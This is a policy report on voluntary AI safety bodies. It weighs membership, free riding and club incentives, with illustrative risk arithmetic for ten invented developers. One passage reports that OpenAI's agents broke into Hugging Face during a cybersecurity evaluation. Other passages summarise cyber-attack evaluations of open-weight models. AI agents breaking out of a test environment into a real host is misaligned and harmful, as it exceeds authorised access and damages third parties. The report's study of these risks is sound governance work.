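# Who must be bound by AI safety norms: membership and exclusion in voluntary governance bodies

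## Voluntary safety bodies and what it means to be bound

A voluntary AI safety body is an organisation or standing agreement that sets rules for how developers build, test, secure or release AI systems. No law requires anyone to join. These rules are safety norms, whether or not a law also enforces them. Most of these bodies deal with frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time, although each body defines them differently.

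A voluntary safety body has authority only over the parties that join it. The harm it exists to prevent can also come from a developer that did not join, a company that hosts other people's models, or a stranger running an open-weight model (one whose developer has published the trained parameters, so that anyone can run it and no one can recall it). A serious accident would hurt members and non-members alike, whoever caused it. Deciding whom to admit therefore involves considering many parties that will never join.

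In late 2026, two of the largest AI developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, were taking part in two voluntary safety efforts, while Google was taking part in one and Meta in neither. *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that OpenAI said on 15 September that it was working on such a body with the other two companies. In November, six governments and ten AI companies backed the "Paris call for AI safety and security", a declaration on testing, early warning and shutdown. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* lists OpenAI and Anthropic among the signers, and Google, Meta and the governments of the United States and China among those who had not signed.

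### Kinds of body

Five kinds of arrangement come up again and again.

- A pledge is a text that parties sign, often with no organisation behind it, and a party that has put its name to one is a signatory.
- An industry forum is a membership organisation in which companies exchange information and work out good practice, such as the Frontier Model Forum, whose director, Meserole (2026), named its six members to a congressional subcommittee as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.
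- A standards body writes technical standards under set rules on participation, voting and appeal.
- A self-regulatory organisation is an industry-run body that writes rules for its members and enforces them, sometimes with powers that a law has given it.
- An alliance is a looser grouping, often drawn from several parts of an industry, whose members support a common aim and take on few duties.

A safety body's name is a poor guide to what kind of body it is. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic tentatively plan to call their new body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), but it is modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a self-regulatory organisation that oversees brokerage firms in the United States.

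### Three questions about who

A body like SAFA raises three separate questions: who must follow a norm, who must be a member, and who must have a say in writing the norm. Discussion tends to start with membership, as if that settled the other two.

A norm might forbid releasing a frontier model without first testing whether it helps people make biological weapons. Every developer of such a model would have to follow it, and perhaps so would the companies that might host an untested one. The governance body's members might be a much smaller group, such as the few developers that can be trusted to share dangerous test results with one another. The drafters most need advice from biologists and public health officials, who will never release a model and have no reason to pay membership dues.

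The SAFA plan has similar gaps. 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese-language account of an earlier American report, writes that Meta and many open-weight developers would probably fall outside the first round of evaluations. SAFA's standards could still apply to them later, once their models reached a capability threshold based on benchmarks SAFA would set. The founders had not settled the membership rules. Meta could therefore face standards from a body it had not joined, at a threshold it had no part in setting. It may also not want to join. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports that its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, rejects industry-wide coordination on safety standards and prefers that each company answer for its own products.

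These details need some caution because they come from unnamed sources in The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* and describe a plan at the stage of choosing a chief executive. OpenAI publicly confirmed only the joint effort.

Who has a say in safety rules draws the most suspicion, because the parties that write a rule may also profit from it. 李 reports a fear in the industry that SAFA would become a barrier to entry and that rivals, especially open-weight developers, would struggle to take part in setting its standards. A White House framework for reviewing frontier models drew a similar complaint. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported that the large companies had read the unpublished text but most open-source developers had not. In Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*,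 Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, a group that campaigns against concentrated economic power, said he thinks many of the companies' views on safety are sincere, but that companies with weak defences against cheaper competitors also have commercial reasons to hold them. A company with a commercial interest can still write a good rule, but a developer that had no say in the rule has little reason to assume it is good.

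A party can also influence norms without having to follow them. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, wants to help shape technical best practice for developing them. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), it offers expertise to an industry-wide effort and says it does not want to mandate requirements.

Confusing the three questions can lead to two mistakes. One is to conclude that every developer must join the body because every developer must follow its norm, which may make the body too large and divided to agree on anything demanding. The other is to conclude that only three companies have a duty to test because only those three have joined.

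### Four ways of being bound

A party is bound by a norm, in the sense that matters for safety, when it would suffer real consequences for breaking it. Those consequences can come from a promise, a contract, dependence on others in the market, or law. If a norm requires testing before release, for example, the consequences for a developer that releases an untested model vary widely.

If a developer breaks a commitment backed only by its promise, it loses reputation. Journalists may write about the breach, staff may be angry, and governments may believe the company less next time, but only if somebody finds out. The Paris call binds in this way for now, since BetaKit notes that it is not yet clear how anyone will enforce the commitments. So does the White House Accord of September 2026, which creates no new regulatory requirements, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants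 Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Promises are easy to make, which helps a pledge gather signatures but makes each signature weaker evidence of how the signer will behave.

If a member breaches a contract or the bylaws it accepted on joining, the other parties may be able to claim damages, suspend it or expel it. The threat of expulsion deters members only if they value membership. Outsiders can judge how binding an agreement is only if they can read its terms. The members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement on sharing information in March 2025, but a comment on an online forum, *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, points out that the full text is not public. Its author could not tell how, or whether, the parties would enforce it.

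Dependence can bind a developer that has not agreed to the norm. A developer needs chips, computing power, hosting, customers and money, and whoever supplies one of these can attach conditions. A party whose product or approval others need is a gatekeeper. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) describes frontier AI as a chain that runs from the model through computing power and applications to deployment, across borders, with no organisation in control of the whole. Laboratories, buyers and investors can each apply pressure separately. A buyer, for example, can write safety questions into its purchasing rules and refuse any supplier that does not answer them. The developer with the untested model would then lose a sale or an account, but this loss quickly becomes smaller if another buyer or host will accept the developer without asking questions.

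Within its territory, the law can fine a developer, stop a release or revoke a licence, whether or not the developer ever agreed. It can also back a private membership body. A US brokerage firm that deals with the public generally has to belong to FINRA, so expulsion can end its business. The AI companies' plan lacks this legal backing. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, had proposed a standards body with US government backing in July 2026, and the three companies at first wanted federal oversight. A draft executive order then failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). SAFA would reportedly set standards for pre-release tests, incident reports and the certification of outside auditors, but the reports did not describe its enforcement powers. SAFA therefore resembles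 FINRA in the standards it would write, but it is not yet clear what would happen to a company that ignored them.

One developer can be bound in several of these ways at once, such as by a public promise, a membership agreement and a customer's conditions that all require the same thing. For a voluntary body, the most important difference between them is consent, because promises and contracts bind only those who make them. An outsider is a party that is neither a member nor a signatory but whose conduct still affects the shared risk. Since it has made no promise or contract, only dependence or law can penalize its breach.

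### Public goods, club goods and free riders

A developer might stay outside a voluntary safety body, or join and then cut corners, partly because of the kind of benefit that safety produces. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) examines that benefit using lessons from climate change, nuclear safety and global health. It uses a standard grid from economics that sorts goods by whether anyone can keep others from enjoying them and whether one party's use leaves less for the rest. An oil reserve is a private good because others can be kept from using it and any use leaves less. Ocean fish are a common good because no one can keep others from fishing, but every catch leaves fewer fish.

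A public good is a benefit from which nobody can be excluded and which one person's use does not reduce. Fewer catastrophic AI accidents would be a public good. If a developer spends three months testing a model and finds a flaw that would have let the model disable a hospital network, this work protects the hospitals and every rival whose business a public disaster would have damaged, but the developer cannot charge any of them for it.

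A club good is also undiminished by use, but its providers can keep non-members out. The Frontier Model Forum runs something close to a members-only threat feed, in which a warning remains just as useful to other firms after one has read it. The Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* says the feed covers flaws in models (including jailbreaks, the inputs that get a model past its safeguards), attempts to steal or manipulate models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. The Forum's own *Progress Update* reports that members have shared vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols, and have made their systems safer as a result, but it gives no figures for how much safer.

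A non-member developer that never receives the warning stays vulnerable to an attack that its rivals already know how to stop, and the resulting accident could hurt members too. The Forum plans to pilot sharing with non-members, beginning with other frontier companies. Each warning it shares makes the world a little safer but also slightly reduces a non-member's reason to join. Club theory, the economics of shared goods that can be withheld from non-members, tries to describe this tension.

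A free rider benefits from others' restraint without sharing the burden. An AI developer that skips testing, for example, saves money and time, reaches customers before its rivals, and still benefits from the accidents that more careful developers prevent. Blomquist and colleagues attribute the problem to the split between private costs and public benefits, because each developer pays for all of its own safety work but captures only part of the gain. If enough developers weigh only their own costs and gains, they will spend less on safety than would be best for them as a group.

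Free riders and outsiders are different groups, since a member may sign the testing rule and quietly ignore it, while an outsider may test more carefully than any member. Free riding is also not inevitable. Blomquist and colleagues borrow the economist Mancur Olson's idea of a "privileged group", actors with so much to gain from a public good that they will supply it whatever others do. They apply the idea to powerful states, but warn that a state acting alone may also speed up a race. A developer with a great deal to lose from a disaster might be in a similar position, though it would also face pressure to keep up with competitors.

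### Ten developers

Some of the later questions need arithmetic, and the real industry changes too fast and discloses too little to supply clean numbers, so this report uses an invented industry of ten developers. A, B and C lead; D, E, F and G follow closely; and H, I and J release open-weight models. Any of the ten could cause an accident that harms everybody, and testing takes each of them time and money.

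These companies are hypothetical and the numbers are illustrative, but the general scenario is plausible. A September 2026 Mozilla report, cited by Tom's Hardware, put the gap between the leading closed American models and their open-weight competitors at just over four months.

Suppose a norm of testing before every release needs to hold for ten developers, A to J. A, B and C found a body and sign a contract to run the tests, which binds only those three. If D, E, F and G all rent computing power from a supplier that starts to require the same tests, the number bound rises to seven, though the body has no new members. H, I and J are still not bound. If they publish their models' weights before a supplier's condition or a law applies to them, it can affect their next release but can't recall the weights they have already published.

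### The steps in order

Anyone who draws the boundary of a voluntary body, or judges a boundary that others have drawn, has nine pieces of work to do:

1. Work out whose conduct creates the shared risk.
2. Give those developers a reason to join and to stay.
3. Justify the norm to the people who never agreed to it.
4. Write the admission rule.
5. Decide who gets a seat and a vote.
6. Keep any exclusion within competition law.
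7. Check that members behave better than they otherwise would.
8. Reach outsiders through their suppliers and buyers.
9. Reach the remaining outsiders through law and treaties.

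## Working out whose conduct creates the shared risk

Each of the ten developers can be careful or careless, but the public faces one overall level of risk. Whoever decides a body's membership needs to know how the developers' separate efforts combine to produce that level, because the same three members could remove most of one danger but very little of another.

### How separate efforts add up

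Economists used to assume that the amount of a public good was the sum of what each person provided. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) described two other patterns. Under a weakest-link rule, everyone gets the smallest amount that any one person provides. If each household maintains one stretch of a town's flood wall, the town floods when water rises above the lowest stretch. Under a best-shot rule, everyone gets the largest amount that any one person provides, as when a town needs one well and several people are drilling.

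The risk of accidents in AI development mostly adds up across developers. If each of ten developers has a small chance of causing a disaster this year, the overall chance is close to the sum of the ten, and making any one developer safer lowers it a little.

Deliberate misuse is closer to a weakest-link problem. Someone who wants help breaking into a hospital's network can ask one model after another, and if nine refuse and the tenth helps, the refusals have only delayed him. The tenth model must be capable enough to help, so the risk depends on the least guarded of the capable models. Blomquist and colleagues apply the same pattern to countries and compare it with disease surveillance, which has to cover every place where an outbreak could start.

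Some safety research fits the best-shot pattern. Blomquist and colleagues give the example of a fundamental advance in formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system meets a specification. One success could serve everybody, so a body set up for this purpose needs a way to spread the result and the teams most likely to succeed, rather than all ten developers.

The pattern also affects how much free riding to expect. Hirshleifer showed that people underprovide a weakest-link good less severely than a summed one, and a best-shot good more severely. A household that neglects its stretch of wall gets flooded itself, while a household that doesn't drill can wait for a neighbour to drill a well. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) had people take turns moving in all three kinds of game, and the results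 strongly supported the theory.

That finding is only partly reassuring about AI misuse. A household that builds a low wall is itself flooded, but a developer with weak safeguards may lose very little when a stranger uses its model to attack a hospital in another country.

### The arithmetic for ten developers

Let p stand for a developer's chance of causing a serious accident in a given year. The chance that it causes none is 1 − p. If the developers' risks are independent, the chance that all ten get through the year safely is the product of those ten numbers, and the chance of at least one accident is

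P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₁₀).

Suppose binding a developer to a norm cuts its risk to a tenth of its starting level. The table gives P for three versions of the invented industry. In the first, every developer starts with a risk of 2% a year. In the second, the leaders A, B and C start at 5% each and the other seven at 0.5%. In the third, the open-weight developers H, I and J start at 5% each and the other seven at 0.5%.

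| Who is bound | Equal risk | Leaders riskiest | Open-weight developers riskiest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 18.3% | 17.2% | 17.2% |
| A, B and C | 13.7% | 4.9% | 16.1% |
| A to G | 7.2% | 3.2% | 14.6% |
| All ten | 2.0% | 1.8% | 1.8% |

If all developers pose equal risk, there is no natural place to stop recruiting. Each additional member lowers P by between 1.5 and 1.8 percentage points, and the tenth lowers it slightly more than the first. A single holdout leaves P at 3.8%, nearly double what it would be with everyone bound. These differences build up over time, so the chance of at least one accident in five years is 52% with three developers bound and 9.5% with all ten.

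If the leaders are the riskiest developers, a club of three achieves most of the possible reduction in risk. The seven outsiders account for most of the 4.9% that remains, so recruiting them is still worthwhile but much less urgent. If the open-weight developers are the riskiest, the same club barely reduces the risk, even though it has the same famous members and they keep their promises just as well.

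The right size for a club therefore depends on how concentrated the risk is, and the number of developers in the industry is a poor guide to that. Nobody has measured these probabilities for real companies, but there is a reasonable case for each version. The leading developers are the first to build models with any given dangerous ability, so they are the most likely source of an accident during training or internal use. Open-weight developers can't repair a model's safeguards after release, so they may matter more for misuse. A body concerned with both dangers may need a separate list of members for each.

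### When the risks are not independent

The formula is correct only if an accident at one developer doesn't make an accident at another more or less likely. Developers share software, test methods, suppliers and staff, so one flaw could affect several at once.

In the extreme case, the accidents of the ten equal-risk developers are perfectly correlated, so they all happen together or not at all. P is then only 2% with nobody bound, but it stays at 2% with nine bound and falls to 0.2% only when the tenth joins. The risk is now a weakest-link risk, set by the riskiest developer instead of the sum across all ten. In a milder case, a shared flaw adds a separate 1% chance of disaster. P would then be about 3.0% instead of 2.0% even with all ten developers bound, and the party to bind would be whoever supplies the flawed component.

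Outsiders may also change their behaviour when others accept a norm. Suppose A, B and C slow down to test, and the other seven cut corners to overtake them, raising their risk from 2% to 3% each. P becomes 19.7%, which is worse than the 18.3% with nobody bound. In this example, the norm makes P higher than it would be with nobody bound once each outsider's risk passes about 2.8%. If the members instead share their fixes with the other seven and lower each outsider's risk to 1.5%, P falls to 10.6% with no change in membership.

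A club's effect depends partly on how outsiders respond to it, so an estimate based only on the number of members can be too high or too low.

### The most optimistic party acts

Shared risk can come from deliberate decisions as well as accidents. Well-meaning developers can disagree, for example, about whether it is wise to publish a model's weights. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse*, showed that when each member of a group can act alone, the group will act too often. In one of their examples, twenty countries could each cool the planet by spraying sulfate particles into the air. Nineteen decide against it, but one decides that the benefits outweigh the costs and cools the planet.

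Each country in the example wants what is best for everyone and makes an honest estimate of whether spraying would help. Some estimates are too high and others too low, but the highest one determines whether spraying happens. The more countries there are, the further above the truth the highest estimate tends to be.

Bostrom and colleagues put this in a simple model. An action has a true value V, which is negative if the action is harmful. Each of N parties estimates V with an independent random error and acts if its estimate is above zero. If F(x) is the probability that an error is no larger than x, the chance that at least one party acts is

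1 − F(−V)ᴺ.

If parties' estimates of an action's value have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1, and the true value is −1, one party acting alone would wrongly go ahead about 16% of the time. With four parties, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 50%, and with ten it is 82%.

Now suppose the action is publishing the weights of a dangerous model, and A, B and C bind themselves not to do it. Seven developers can still act, so the chance that at least one does is 70%. If only H, I and J can still act, the chance is 40%. Restraint by most of the industry therefore leaves a large chance of a mistake. If all ten pooled their estimates and followed the average, they would make that mistake less than once in a thousand times.

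Real developers would not match these figures. They read many of the same test results, so they tend to make the same errors. This makes a lone optimist less likely, but it also makes the average of their estimates less reliable. Developers also profit from releasing models, which makes a lone optimist more likely.

The paper gives several remedies. The parties can share their evidence and reasoning. They can leave the decision to the group or to an existing institution, even if they privately disagree with the result. Or each can demand a stronger case before acting, because its estimate will only matter if everyone else's is lower. In one version of the model, two parties should each act only if their estimate is above 0.54, and four parties only if it is above 1. A developer can apply the last remedy without joining a governance body if it accepts the reasoning and has some idea how many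 others are in the same position.

The opposite problem can arise when every party has to agree before the group acts, as with a treaty that takes effect only when every signatory has ratified it. The most pessimistic party then decides, and the group acts too rarely. A body that gives each member a veto over releases would replace too many releases with too few.

Some critics think the unilateralist's curse is overrated. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* notes that Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, concede that history does not clearly support a rule of conforming to the group. People who acted against the prevailing view have sometimes been right. The model also predicts that a valuable action is very likely to go ahead when many parties can take it, even if some are too cautious. The objection is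 most convincing for reversible actions and weaker for publishing model weights, which cannot be undone.

### How long the leaders' restraint lasts

When leading AI developers hold back a dangerous capability, it stays out of circulation only until someone else develops and releases it. The lag between closed and open-weight models gives a rough idea of how long that takes.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, found that the best open-weight models lagged the leading models by an average of four months in the first five months of 2026. Its earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months. Epoch AI compares models using an index that combines results from many benchmarks. For each day, its researchers took the best open-weight model then available and looked for the latest date on which the leading model was not significantly better. The 2026 lag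 grows to six months if the open-weight model must score strictly higher than the closed model it is catching up with.

The true gap may be wider. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers tune them more heavily to the public ones. It also notes that the leading companies don't always release their best models. *How far behind are open models* compared public and private benchmarks and concluded that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

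An average across many skills can also hide the one that matters for a particular norm. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models directly on cyberattacks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, put open-weight models four to seven months behind the frontier, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting software flaws, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. On longer simulated attacks, it matched one released almost seven months earlier, though AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it had fewer simulations. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a newer estimate, from October, of six to seven months for cyber capabilities. The two organisations used different tests, so the higher figure doesn't show that the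 gap has widened.

Suppose that in January A, B and C each have a model that can break into a company's network, and all three promise never to release it. Given these lags, a similarly capable open-weight model would appear between May and August. If defenders spend the first three months learning what the model can do, they have one to four months left to repair their systems. The promise would therefore delay public access to the ability by about half a year. The delay might be longer if open-weight developers had been catching up partly by training on the leaders' outputs, since they couldn't do that with an unreleased model.

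AISI warns that the estimated lag on cyber tasks doesn't indicate the lag in other abilities, so a body worried about biological weapons needs its own measurement. It also warns that the past lag can't predict how soon open-weight models will match the unusually large jumps that the closed models Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

Models that trail the leaders can also be dangerous. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by UK AISI and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that Kimi K3, a Chinese model due for open-weight release that July, was significantly less capable than the newest frontier models. In a simulated attack on a company network, it reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models and 11 for GLM-5.2, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model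 Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. The agencies still judged that it could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own, once someone had directed it and given it initial access.

Cost matters too, because cheaper attacks let more people try more often. AISI estimated that one long simulated attack cost about $85 with the closed models Opus 4.5 and 4.6, $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which is also open-weight but did not get as far.

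### Parties that build no frontier model

The conduct of parties other than the ten developers also matters. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) adds cloud providers, regulators, civil society and the operators of critical infrastructure such as power grids. The paper focuses on what happens after prevention fails. A cloud provider might have to shut down an account within minutes, and a hospital might have to disconnect its systems, but companies' safety policies mostly cover what happens inside the company. Mengesha proposes that all these parties file plans in advance stating what they would do if a given event occurred.

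Events in 2026 showed that testing can itself put outsiders at risk. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for download. METR, which evaluates frontier models, reported in August that the agents had been taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation. Tests that the contractor Irregular ran that year also led to incidents.

A norm requiring tests before release might not have prevented this kind of harm, and could increase it by leading to more tests. The norm also needs to cover how evaluators isolate a model from the internet, who can stop a test, and how quickly evaluators warn anyone the model reaches. A promise by the developer alone doesn't bind the contractor that sets up the test environment. If several developers use the same contractor, its mistakes put them all at risk of causing harm, like the common flaw in the arithmetic above.

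Hugging Face was the victim of the July break-in, but as a host it can also affect how quickly a dangerous model spreads. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, helped the company respond to the attack. A rule that kept such models out of everyone's hands would also have removed that tool, a drawback to weigh against the rule's benefit. The same article notes that the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models reportedly leaves out open models so far.

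Safety norms rarely need to bind victims, whose conduct doesn't create the danger. Victims should still be warned, and they often know first when something has gone wrong.

Choosing members by country can also leave out important parties. *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (Ryan, 2026) criticises a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for democracies to coordinate AI regulation among themselves. Ryan argues that a biological weapon made with AI would threaten people whatever their governments' alliances, and that inspectors need access to the places where the risk is, including those in countries the coalition doesn't trust. He grants that inspection is hard, and notes that talks on verifying the ban on biological weapons collapsed in 2001. A small coalition can still reduce the risk from its own members, but it can't assume that the countries it trusts are the ones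 where the danger lies.

### A procedure for ranking who must be bound

The ranking can begin with rough numbers, as long as whoever makes it writes down the assumptions.

1. Choose one harm and one norm. "AI risk" is too broad, because a developer can be central to one danger and irrelevant to another.
2. Decide whether the harm depends on the sum of everyone's conduct, the weakest link or the best shot.
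3. List every party that could cause the harm or stop it, including hosts, evaluators and suppliers. Mark which of them have the relevant ability now, and use the measured lag to estimate when the others will have it.
4. Estimate each party's risk if it is unbound and if it is bound, as a range.
5. Work out how far the total risk would fall if that party alone were bound, and rank the parties by the size of the fall.
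6. Repeat the calculation with shared causes, and with outsiders who react by speeding up or by copying the members' precautions.

For a summed risk, the fall in total risk in step 5 equals the drop in the party's own risk multiplied by the chance that nobody else has an accident. In the version of the industry where the leaders are riskiest, binding one leader lowers total risk by about 3.9 percentage points, while binding one of the other seven lowers it by about 0.4. A body with limited time should therefore approach the leaders first.

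For weakest-link risks, the calculation has to include groups of parties as well as individual ones. If H and I both have poor safeguards, binding H alone may achieve nothing, because anyone H refuses can go to I. Ranking them one at a time would put both at the bottom, even though binding them together could do the most good.

The result is a ranking of whose conduct needs to change. It doesn't show who would be willing to join or what would persuade them. Blomquist and colleagues warn that treating safety as everyone's responsibility can weaken the accountability of the few developers with the most power over it, and the ranking helps to avoid this.

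The clearest sign that the ranking is wrong would be a serious incident or near miss involving a party near the bottom of the list or missing from it. Repeated incidents traced to the same contractor or piece of software suggest that the list has the wrong kind of party at the top. If misuse of members' models falls but misuse of outsiders' models rises by a similar amount, the harm probably follows the weakest-link pattern and the body has been treating it as a sum. A sudden fall in the open-weight lag means that parties marked as a problem for next year are a problem now. If adjusting one uncertain estimate completely changes the ranking, the body should get a better estimate before it settles its boundary.

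## Giving developers a reason to join and stay

Once a voluntary body has ranked developers by how much their conduct matters, it knows which ones to approach. Each will want to know what membership requires and what it offers that outsiders can't get for free. Fewer accidents would benefit outsiders too, so that alone won't persuade a free rider to join. The body also needs to offer a club good, meaning a benefit that only members receive.

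### Buchanan's theory of clubs

Buchanan (1965), in *An Economic Theory of Clubs*, analyzes goods that fall between purely private and purely public. His main example is a swimming pool. A family that can't justify the cost of its own pool might pay for a share of one. Each extra family lowers the others' share of the cost but makes the pool more crowded. The club is at its best size when the money one more family would save each member equals the value of the enjoyment each would lose to crowding.

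Suppose a pool costs $1,800 a year, and each family values it at $300, less $2 for every family that uses it. If s families share the cost equally, each one's net gain is

300 − 2s − 1,800/s.

Each family in a pool club gains $100 if ten families join, $180 if thirty do, and $150 if sixty do, so the best size for the club is thirty families. If the club builds a pool that costs twice as much and halves the crowding, the best size rises to sixty. The Fraser Institute's *Clubs and Externalities* (2023), an introduction to Buchanan's work, points out that a club therefore has to choose its pool and its membership together.

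The club also needs a cheap way to keep non-members out, such as a fence. For a purely public good, one more user doesn't reduce what the others get, so Buchanan concludes that any club of limited size is too small. He notes that his theory covers only people who join for the costs and benefits of the good itself, not for company.

When AI developers form a group to share warnings about attacks, each new member can supply more warnings but could also leak dangerous details. This is a form of crowding, because members who worry about leaks may start to withhold their most useful warnings.

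Unlike a family that doesn't belong to a swimming pool, a developer outside a safety body can cause the accident its members fear. Buchanan's best size is the best size for members, which could be much smaller than the number of developers the public needs the norm to bind.

### Reputation as the members-only benefit

In *Green Clubs*, Potoski and Prakash (2013) adapted Buchanan's theory to voluntary environmental programmes, whose members promise to do more for the environment than the law requires. Members of a green club pay for cleaner air or water, which everybody enjoys, rather than for something they use themselves, such as a swimming club's pool. In return, they get the right to advertise their membership, which is a club good.

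A programme's name is valuable because outsiders know so little about what firms do. A customer, bank or regulator might want to reward a cleaner factory but have no way to tell which factory is cleaner. A hospital choosing between two AI suppliers has the same difficulty, since it can't inspect either supplier's safety tests. Any firm can claim to be careful, but a claim backed by a programme is more credible, partly because no single firm can change the programme's rules.

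Following a green club's rules usually costs much more than its membership fees. *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, Potoski and Prakash's study of the environmental management standard ISO 14001, cites initial costs of $25,000 to more than $100,000 per facility. They interviewed managers at three certified plants, one of whom doubted that most consumers recognised the certificate. All nine regulators they interviewed recognised it and took it as a sign of some commitment to the environment. An AI safety body's name might likewise matter more to regulators and large corporate buyers than to the public.

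A strict standard gives members a better reputation but attracts fewer of them, because more firms find that the rewards don't cover the cost. Some programmes use several levels to ease this conflict. LEED, a certification scheme for buildings, has four levels, from Certified to Platinum, so that builders can choose how much to do. An AI body could similarly have a basic level for all developers and a higher one for those that accept outside inspection, though buyers would have to understand the difference.

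The reputational value of membership also depends on how many firms join. Potoski and Prakash expect it to rise at first, because a larger programme is better known. But if every firm belongs, membership no longer identifies the most careful ones. Reputation is therefore better at attracting the first members than the last.

Members also need to trust the programme's future rules. Its sponsors might build a reputation for strictness and then quietly weaken the standard, which would cheat the buyers. Or they might tighten it after firms have paid to comply and would find it expensive to leave. A developer is more likely to join and stay if the body makes it hard to change the rules suddenly in either direction.

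### When a club holds together

*On the stability of collusive price leadership* (d'Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues, 1983) studies cartels, groups of firms that keep the price of what they sell high. Competitors outside a cartel can charge the higher price without limiting their own sales, and the paper finds that they take a disproportionate share of the gains. It nevertheless proves that a stable cartel always exists when a finite number of firms all have the same costs.

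In a stable group, no member can gain by leaving and no outsider can gain by joining. Strantza restates these conditions in a paper on climate agreements.

The ten invented developers, A to J, show how hard this can be. Suppose that following a testing norm costs a developer 3 units of profit and makes each of the ten, itself included, better off by 1. If n developers test, each of them gets n − 3 and each outsider gets n. They would all get 7 if everyone tested and 0 if nobody did. But a developer that leaves saves 3 and loses only the 1 it got from its own testing. It gains 2 however many others remain, so the members leave.

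A members-only benefit worth at least 2 removes the reason to leave. A small body might have trouble providing that much, since a reputation or an exchange of warnings is worth more when more developers contribute. Suppose each member adds 0.4 to the benefit that every member receives, so a body with n members gives each of them 0.4n.

| Members | Each member, no extra benefit | Each member, with the extra benefit | Each outsider |
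|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 1.2 | 3 |
| 4 | 1 | 2.6 | 4 |
| 5 | 2 | 4.0 | 5 |
| 6 | 3 | 5.4 | 6 |
| 9 | 6 | 9.6 | 9 |
| 10 | 7 | 11.0 | – |

A member deciding whether to leave should compare what it gets now with what an outsider gets when the club has one fewer member. In a club of four, a member gets 2.6 and could get 3 by leaving. Its departure makes membership even less attractive to the other three, and the club collapses. In a club of five, a member gets 4 whether it stays or leaves, and we assume it stays. A sixth developer would get 5.4 by joining and 5 by staying out, so it joins. The next developer gains even more by joining, and the club grows until it includes all ten.

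These developers could end up with full membership or no club, and both are stable. The outcome depends on whether five of them join at roughly the same time.

The result changes if the benefit is a reputation that fades as membership becomes universal. Suppose each member of a club of n gets 0.1 × n × (11 − n). That is 2.4 in a club of three, 3 in a club of five or six, and 2.4 again in a club of eight. A ninth member would get only 1.8, less than the 2 it gives up by joining. The club therefore starts easily but stops growing at eight members. If the two developers left outside are the least careful, and the danger is misuse, the body might prevent very little harm even if it is large and well respected.

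Real developers would differ in what they gain and lose by joining. A leading developer with many corporate customers might gain a lot from a safety certificate, while one that gives its models away might gain almost nothing. The two conditions also assume that each party ignores how others will respond to its choice. A developer might stay in a club that leaves it slightly worse off if it expects that others would follow it out.

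### Minimum participation clauses

Even if all ten developers would be better off in a full club, none wants to join first. If developer A joins alone, it gives up 3, gains 1 from its own testing and receives a members-only benefit of 0.4, for a net loss of 1.6. Each developer has reason to wait until four others have joined.

A minimum participation clause solves this problem by delaying everyone's obligations until a stated number or share of parties has joined. If the ten developers set the number at five, A can sign immediately and has no obligations until four others have signed. Each of the five then gets 4 instead of 0, and the other five developers have a reason to follow.

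The clause can also discourage departures if the agreement lapses whenever membership falls below the minimum. A developer that left a club of five would then get 0, because it could no longer benefit from the others' testing.

The best minimum in this example is just large enough for the club to grow without further help. If the minimum is three, the founders each get 1.2 and stay, because the agreement would lapse if any of them left. But a fourth developer would get 2.6 by joining and 3 by staying out, so the club stays at three. If the minimum is ten, a single developer can block the agreement or demand concessions for its signature.

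A minimum-membership clause may not be able to replace the members-only benefit, because a developer that refuses to sign can expect the others to go ahead without it. Suppose the minimum is ten and there is no extra benefit. If the clause is enforced, each of the ten developers gets 7 if all sign and 0 if any refuses, so all ten should sign. But if J refuses, the other nine would get 6 each by going ahead without J, and nothing by giving up. J can guess that they will go ahead, which would give it 9 as an outsider instead of 7 as a member.

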